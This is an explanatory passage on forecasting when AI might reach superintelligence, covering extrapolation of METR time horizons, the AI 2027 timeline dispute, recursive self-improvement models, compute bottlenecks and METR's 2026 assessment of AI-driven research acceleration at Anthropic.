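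This reply works better for ranking models than for identifying superintelligence. The definition requires an AI to excel at virtually all cognitive tasks, so its weakest abilities matter most, and an average can hide them. On the ten-ability test, an AI with full marks on nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, yet it couldn't remember what it had learned about a job from one week to the next. The average could keep rising for years while one missing ability prevented superintelligence. It could also rise slowly until someone developed the missing ability, and then superintelligence would arrive much sooner than we would have predicted from the average.

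### No mark for superintelligence

Even a perfect trend line can't show when AI will reach superintelligence unless we know which value on the scale corresponds to it. For perplexity, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. But that is a guess about the next part of the scale, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The Capabilities Index has no agreed value even for human level, let alone for superintelligence.

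A time horizon seems a natural target because people understand its units, but it can't measure tasks that one person could never complete. Forecasters often treat a horizon of one month as important for automating jobs, and Lewis notes that the AI Futures Project has considered horizons of roughly 3 to 125 years at 80% success. These horizons count the hours one person would need to complete a task. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have taken to discover general relativity. Most would never have managed it, so the task has no human completion time and can't be placed on METR's scale. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by problems that would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years, and many of those problems couldn't be placed on the scale either.

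## Extending measured trends to a threshold

Since no scale has a mark for superintelligence, forecasters who extrapolate have to choose one themselves. They take a measure, fit a growth rate to its recent history, decide at what value the event would happen, and work out when the trend will get there. For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace, the calculation is

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

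Kinniment and colleagues measured a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long, and the base-2 logarithm of 6.2 gives 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in a little over nine months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025), in which METR introduced the measure, found a slower rate of one doubling every seven months. The table repeats the calculation for longer tasks and for this slower rate.

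| Target horizon | Doublings to go | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 months (autumn 2030) | 90 months (spring 2034) |

If the doubling time is wrong by some percentage, the estimated wait is wrong by the same percentage. An error in the threshold matters less because the wait depends on the threshold's logarithm. Setting the threshold ten times too low underestimates the wait by 3.3 doublings, or one year at the faster rate. But nobody knows the right threshold even to within a factor of ten. The thresholds in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 1,200. METR's data give no reason to choose one row over another, and they don't show that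 an AI that reached any of these thresholds would be superintelligent.

The current time horizon is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the test. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months at the current pace.

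The doubling time depends on which years go into the fit. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. According to *METR Time Horizons*, shortening the doubling time from seven months to three and a half raises growth from about 3.3 times a year to ten times. A longer record has more data points, but many of them come from a time when companies trained models differently, and limiting the fit to current methods leaves only a few models.

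### From a date to a probability

To get a probability, a forecaster replaces each single input with several possible values and says how likely each value is. Suppose she gives each of the table's three horizons a one in three chance of being the threshold at which the event happens, and gives equal chances to doubling times of 3.6, 5 and 7 months. Of the nine equally likely combinations, four reach the threshold by the end of 2028 and seven by the end of 2030, so her probabilities for the event are 44% and 78%.

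If she also assigns a 30% chance that no time horizon on software tasks would be enough, her probabilities drop to 31% and 54%. She got a starting point and some plausible growth rates from METR's data, but the rest, including the 30% and the weights on the three horizons, was her own judgement.

Published models use smooth distributions instead of three values. A computer draws from them at random many times and counts how often the event happens by each date. The method is the same and depends just as much on the forecaster's choices.

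### The shape of the curve

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time, but many forecasters expect doublings to get faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives a common reason: an AI with the planning and error-correction skills to finish a task of several weeks should also be able to finish one of several months. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the curve would have to reach infinity at some point.

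Growth can also slow down. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

The next table also starts from 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, but each later doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Target horizon | Doublings get shorter | Doublings stay the same | Doublings get longer |
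|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| Work-year | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 100 work-years | 27 months | 46 months | 87 months |

The three curves give nearly the same forecast for next year, but their dates for the most distant target differ by five years. It is hard to tell from past data which curve is right. For example, two curves could both rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, one with a constant doubling time and the other with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Between those dates, they would never differ by more than about 23%, and the uncertainty in a single model's horizon can be several times larger than that.

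Epoch AI ran a more thorough test in April, using eight curves and four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. But several accelerating curves also did well on each of the three, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

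These curves lead to very different forecasts. Two straight lines suggest that reasoning models brought a one-time change of pace, and the new pace may continue, whereas a hyperbola implies that the pace will keep rising. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, favours the first interpretation for the Capabilities Index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company led the field after its own change, the industry can look as if it keeps accelerating, although each company sped up only once. The data for each company are sparse, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

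The tasks used to measure progress can also affect the shape of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, so the tasks may explain part of the acceleration measured in that period. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support to extrapolating from today's longer horizons.

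### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. A supplement forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder. One of its two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons.

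titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, took that method apart. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. On that second curve, the time needed for n doublings is

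time = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

However many doublings are needed, they take no more than 45 months in total. The curve reaches infinity at that limit. The computational physicist titotal showed that this happens whatever the starting horizon. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still put the arrival of a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the project's own code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

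titotal accepts that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. It is more damaging that a measured starting value had so little effect on the answer, while the 10% had a very large effect even though the original model treated it as exactly known and offered little evidence for it. titotal also doubted the argument that longer tasks get progressively easier for AI. Short tasks have plenty of tutorials and worked examples to learn from, whereas a year-long project requires experience that nobody has written down in that form.

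The threshold was just as uncertain. One forecaster on the team, Nikola Jurkovic, required a horizon of 1.5 months, and another, Eli Lifland, required ten years. Those figures are 6.3 doublings apart, which adds about 28 months to the forecast on the exponential curve.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed with parts of it. He dropped one argument for a faster-than-exponential curve, and a revised version of the model allowed for uncertainty in the 10%. He replied publicly that the model was the "least bad" one available and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to past data before anyone based decisions on a model, so they disagree partly about what a weak model is good for. Lifland's defence justifies publishing the model but doesn't make its dates reliable.

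### What drives the trend

A trend can continue only as long as its causes do. Much of AI's progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Forecasters combine the two into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, a company's effective compute triples without any new chips.

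Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on it grows about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying gives

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

One estimate of growth in effective compute, rounded down, is ten times a year. If that trend lasted a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion.

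Errors in the estimated growth rates also compound. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would raise annual growth in effective compute to 22.5-fold. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, annual growth would fall to 4.5-fold. After four years, effective compute would have grown about 400-fold at the low rate, 10,000-fold at the central rate and more than 250,000-fold at the high rate.

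Effective compute that grows tenfold a year doubles 3.3 times a year, as does a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. On these estimates, the horizon has recently been doubling about once for each doubling of effective compute. If that relation held and spending levelled off, the horizon would double every 5.5 months, and the wait for a horizon of 100 work-years would grow from 46 months to 71. But the relation may not hold. Genewein and colleagues consider growth in effective compute easier to forecast than the capabilities it will produce. Capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each further step might take many times more compute than the one before.

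### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model extends the time-horizon trend over effective compute instead of calendar time. Each forecaster estimates how fast time horizons are doubling now, whether successive doublings get easier or harder, and what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model uses these estimates to calculate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, including any speed-up from AI doing research, and gives the date when effective compute reaches that level.

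When the project introduced this model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because the model treated AI's contribution to research differently, and less because of new evidence about AI. A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

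Cutting the threshold to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. So a good part of the change in his forecast came from his revised opinion about the threshold, and the rest came from faster measured progress.

The AI Futures Model's greatest weakness is the shape of its curve, which depends on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, singles out this parameter. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work might give a narrower range.

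By August the AI Futures Project had come to a similar view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagreed strongly about how far the trend would bend upwards. They added coding uplift and revenue as other ways to set the requirement.

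Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The usual formula gives

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

which leads to May 2028. The finish line matters less here than it did for time horizons. Requiring an uplift of 40 instead of 20 would add only about five months.

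The weakest input to Kokotajlo's forecast is the present uplift from AI. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which are probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027. The growth rate is also partly a guess. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months to allow for one unusually strong model, and then to 5 months because colleagues whose judgement he respects thought progress was slower.

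The revenue method extends the trend in AI companies' income to a level that might accompany automated coding. Companies can count income more reliably than engineers can estimate their own speed-up, but it is even less clear what amount would signal the milestone. In its 2025 description of the model, the project calculated that income of $20 billion a year would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1 times annually. It acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off.

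All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised Lifland and colleagues and somewhat reassured them. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and their sense of when automation is likely could have influenced each choice. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs independently.

### A trend that changed slope

Even a trend with years of data behind it can change abruptly. A recent example is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the figures that OpenAI published in November. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power used to train it, would suggest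 a slowdown, because each further doubling of computing power reduces the loss by a smaller amount.

OpenAI's mathematics model is at about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Closing that gap would take five or six months at the new rate, or about three years at the old one. Someone making this forecast in January 2026 would have had more than three years of data supporting the old rate.

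It is unclear which rate to use now. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the steep part may be a one-off recovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems and then quickly used the ideas and computing power it had accumulated. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, so some of this year's fall only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. If gw is right, the average over the whole period, about 0.06 a year, may be a better guide than either slope. At that rate, the gap would close in a little over a year.

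The Epoch Capabilities Index and a second capability index, MCI, don't show the break from trend seen in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, covers a METR note of 5 December on why the measures differ. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they generate while working on a problem. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that skill, but performance on a long task can depend heavily on it. Forecasters would therefore conclude that progress sped up sharply in 2026 if they extended the loss curve, but not if they extended either index.

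## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will keep working in the same way. That is doubtful for AI because AI now does part of the research that improves it, so progress can change the speed of later progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour. More labour raises the total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments. More research effort produces more capable AI. The loop can weaken as researchers use up the easy improvements and each further gain takes more work. Extra labour may also achieve little if there are too few chips to test new ideas.

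### The simple model

Let S be software performance, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed number of chips can do, and let E be all the research effort so far. The simplest model connects them with one number, r:

S = E^r

Here r measures the returns to research: the number of times software performance (S) doubles when cumulative research effort (E) doubles once. Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r).

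Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. AI that is twice as good does research twice as fast. Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, and the AI gets through that research at twice the speed. Dividing one by the other gives

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

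If r is 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 256 years | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
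| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months |

When r is above 1, the total time stays finite however many doublings there are. At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take 4.6 years. This is almost the same curve that titotal criticised in *AI 2027*, where each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Real software can't improve forever, so the model must fail at some point, but we can't use it to work out when.

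Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a factor of 1,000 equals about three years of recent progress. A forecaster still has to judge whether three more years of progress at that rate, or ten, would be enough for superintelligence.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop in terms of elasticities, including the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when algorithms get 1% better. Progress accelerates if this elasticity is above 1. In the simple model it equals 2 − 1/r, which is 0.75 when r is 0.8 and 1.17 when r is 1.2.

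The assumption that AI does all the research is a large one. If AI instantly finished 90% of a researcher's work and none of the rest, the researcher would be at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period when AI can do only some of the research. In that model, better technology lets each chip do more research on the tasks AI can already handle, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so too little work on one limits the value of work on the others. AI could therefore become very efficient at most research tasks and still speed up research only modestly until it can do the remaining ones.

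### Which side of 1?

To estimate r, researchers divide the number of times software performance has doubled by the number of times cumulative research effort has doubled over the same period. Both are hard to measure.

Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, which is 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. If cumulative research effort doubles twice a year, r is about 0.8 on the low estimate and 1.3 on the high one. With a first doubling of six months, ten doublings would take 13 years at the low value of r and less than three at the high value. So uncertainty about the efficiency figure alone is enough to put r on either side of 1.

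*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also notes that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level. It is unclear whether this is the right measure of software quality, and other measures may give different returns.

The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. Part of the progress attributed to research may therefore have come from buying more chips, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed.

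Counting research effort is difficult too. A narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed ideas, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. The estimate of r depends on how fast the count grows. If the narrow field grew faster than its neighbours, a narrow count exaggerates the growth in effort and makes the estimate of r too low.

Some of these errors bias the estimate of r upward and others downward, so correcting for them might lower or raise it. Davidson, who has followed the question closely, thinks it "could still go either way" whether progress will accelerate once AI does all the research.

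### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI systems that do AI research need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model, faster thinking produces proportionally more research, even though the number of chips stays the same. Critics think these systems would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, both set to 1 today, a standard formula for research output is

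output = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C, a case called Cobb-Douglas. The table shows research output when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
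| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, labour alone can raise research output only up to a limit. Even at exactly 1, the feedback loop is much weaker, because AI that is twice as good raises research output by a factor of only √2. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. At an r of 1.2, ten doublings would take about 17 years instead of three.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is near 0, which would stop the loop almost completely. They had limited data on research computing and wages, and they conclude that the answer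 is highly sensitive to how one models AI research.

The best argument for a compute bottleneck is that some ideas only show their value at full scale. A company with a fixed number of chips can't run ever larger tests, however many capable AI researchers it has, so it might never discover improvements that work only in very large models.

By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists ways to make progress with fewer chips. AI researchers might extrapolate better from small experiments, choose approaches that need less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments. Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If every doubling of software performance halved the computing power needed for an informative experiment, a fixed number of chips could run twice as many experiments, and an r just above 1 would again be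 enough for acceleration.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an experiment of a given size stays informative as models improve. If each new generation of models needs proportionally larger experiments, the savings from better software disappear.

More chips might not be enough either. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they can divide the work, coordinate and combine the results. Most models of an intelligence explosion leave out these limits.

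### Inside Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had little data from inside the companies where the loop would start. On 5 November, METR published a study of one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for data analysis.

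METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year appeared to equal its progress in the previous two years.

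The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

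The figure also depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. "Twice as fast" also requires equal steps on the Capabilities Index to represent equal gains in ability, which is only an assumption.

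METR tentatively guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

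Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold anything that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't check either. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

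Anthropic's own statements are consistent with METR's estimate. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which it sets at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much. METR also thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July.

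The assessment is relevant to all three stages of the loop. Davidson now thinks more capable AI supplies much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind less about compute bottlenecks. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. But a shortage of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace, as it does in the table above when σ is 0.8. A doubling is too small to reveal such a ceiling.

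### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. Since growth in training compute did not speed up, software must account for the whole change. With Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, software would have to improve about 2.7 to 3.2 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3.

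Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, and experiments have not sped up, then labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers have also been using up easy improvements faster for several months, and after allowing for that, Cotra estimates growth of perhaps 10 times. She describes this as every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside.

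Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, 12 times, in informal Slack polls. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the speed-up is close to that large. By his calculation, a company whose AI made researchers even 7 times faster would rather fire 98% of them than give up the AI, and he suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a speed-up of 4 times very unlikely.

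OpenAI asked its researchers more concretely what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of only about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12. This probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 already helped somewhat. The answers also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

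Tadepalli's other possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is an increase in computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as it did training compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing power beyond its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Tadepalli considers above-trend growth extremely likely, since a company with more productive researchers should give them more chips.

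If this effect multiplies with the 1.12 from AI labour, the product is about 1.4. That matches METR's estimate with other companies' models included but falls well short of 1.9, so Tadepalli's explanation fits much better if the lower estimate is right. He also attributes some of this effect to AI, because he argues that AI made the extra experiments worth running. But a company can't keep raising its experimental computing power without buying more chips or taking them from other uses, so this source of acceleration would be harder to sustain.

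### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts. They estimated that AI was now speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The estimated speedup was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

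In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the project's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same update, they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
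|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its sense for promising experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
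| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

If the forecasters also require a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the last method gives a later date, because progress usually speeds up more quickly than that in a model that reaches 1.7 by November.

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Most rely on data about Anthropic or on its staff's impressions. The simulation method has the added weakness that it discards almost every history the model considered likely, then relies on the model for the few that remain. The model may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for its failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

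Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not as far. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year.

Tadepalli objects most strongly to the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a product of AI research. Many people with later forecasts think it will also need data and experience from outside AI research, which an automated researcher can't generate by thinking faster. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so a forecaster who already expected progress to stall at that later step could accept all of its conclusions and move their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 without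 changing their forecast for superintelligence.

According to Tadepalli, Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks this year, although its research automation results look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. That would be surprising if AI's help with research were already determining which company leads. Naam found that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons predict. Both findings make it riskier to generalize from one company's acceleration to the whole industry, though neither shows that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

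### Why one measurement moved forecasts so far

In a model with feedback, a small difference in today's speed-up becomes a large one within a year. Suppose AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November 2026. The part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold in six months. If it keeps growing at that rate, the speed-up will be nearly 10 by November 2027. If the November 2026 figure were 1.3 instead, the same calculation would give only 1.7 a year later. Both 1.3 and 1.7 are plausible readings of METR's evidence on the November 2026 speed-up.

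The result was also a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An observation that a forecaster thought very unlikely should change their forecast more than one they expected, provided they trust it. (Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.)

How far a forecaster should change her estimate depends on that trust. For example, a forecaster might start with a 4% chance that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. She gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 an 80% chance if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't, so her overall probability is 22%. She then reads METR's report and asks how much more likely such a report would be if the speed-up were real than if it weren't.

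| How much likelier the report is if the speed-up is real | Chance that the speed-up is real | Chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 4% | 22% |
| 3 times | 11% | 27% |
| 10 times | 29% | 38% |
| 50 times | 68% | 61% |
| The report settles the matter | 100% | 80% |

The last row shows the result of keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. Someone who worries about the choice of benchmarks, the uncounted experimental computing power and the 1.4 from other companies' models might choose 3 or 10 instead. The redacted evidence could justify a higher or lower figure, but only METR and Anthropic have seen it. Everyone else has to decide how much to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR found ambiguous.

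## Starting from history, comparable cases and the brain

In the last example, a forecaster raised their estimate from 4% to 29% after seeing evidence that was ten times more likely if AI's speed-up was real than if it wasn't. The same evidence would have raised a starting estimate of 40% to 87%. So the result depends on the starting probability, which statisticians call a prior, as well as on the evidence.

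A prior usually comes from counting past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year from the share of similar houses that burned down last year. There are no known cases of superintelligence to count, so forecasters have looked for substitutes in the years people have spent trying to build AGI, in the record of other technologies, and in the human brain. An estimate of the probability of AGI by a given date is only an upper limit on the probability of superintelligence by that date.

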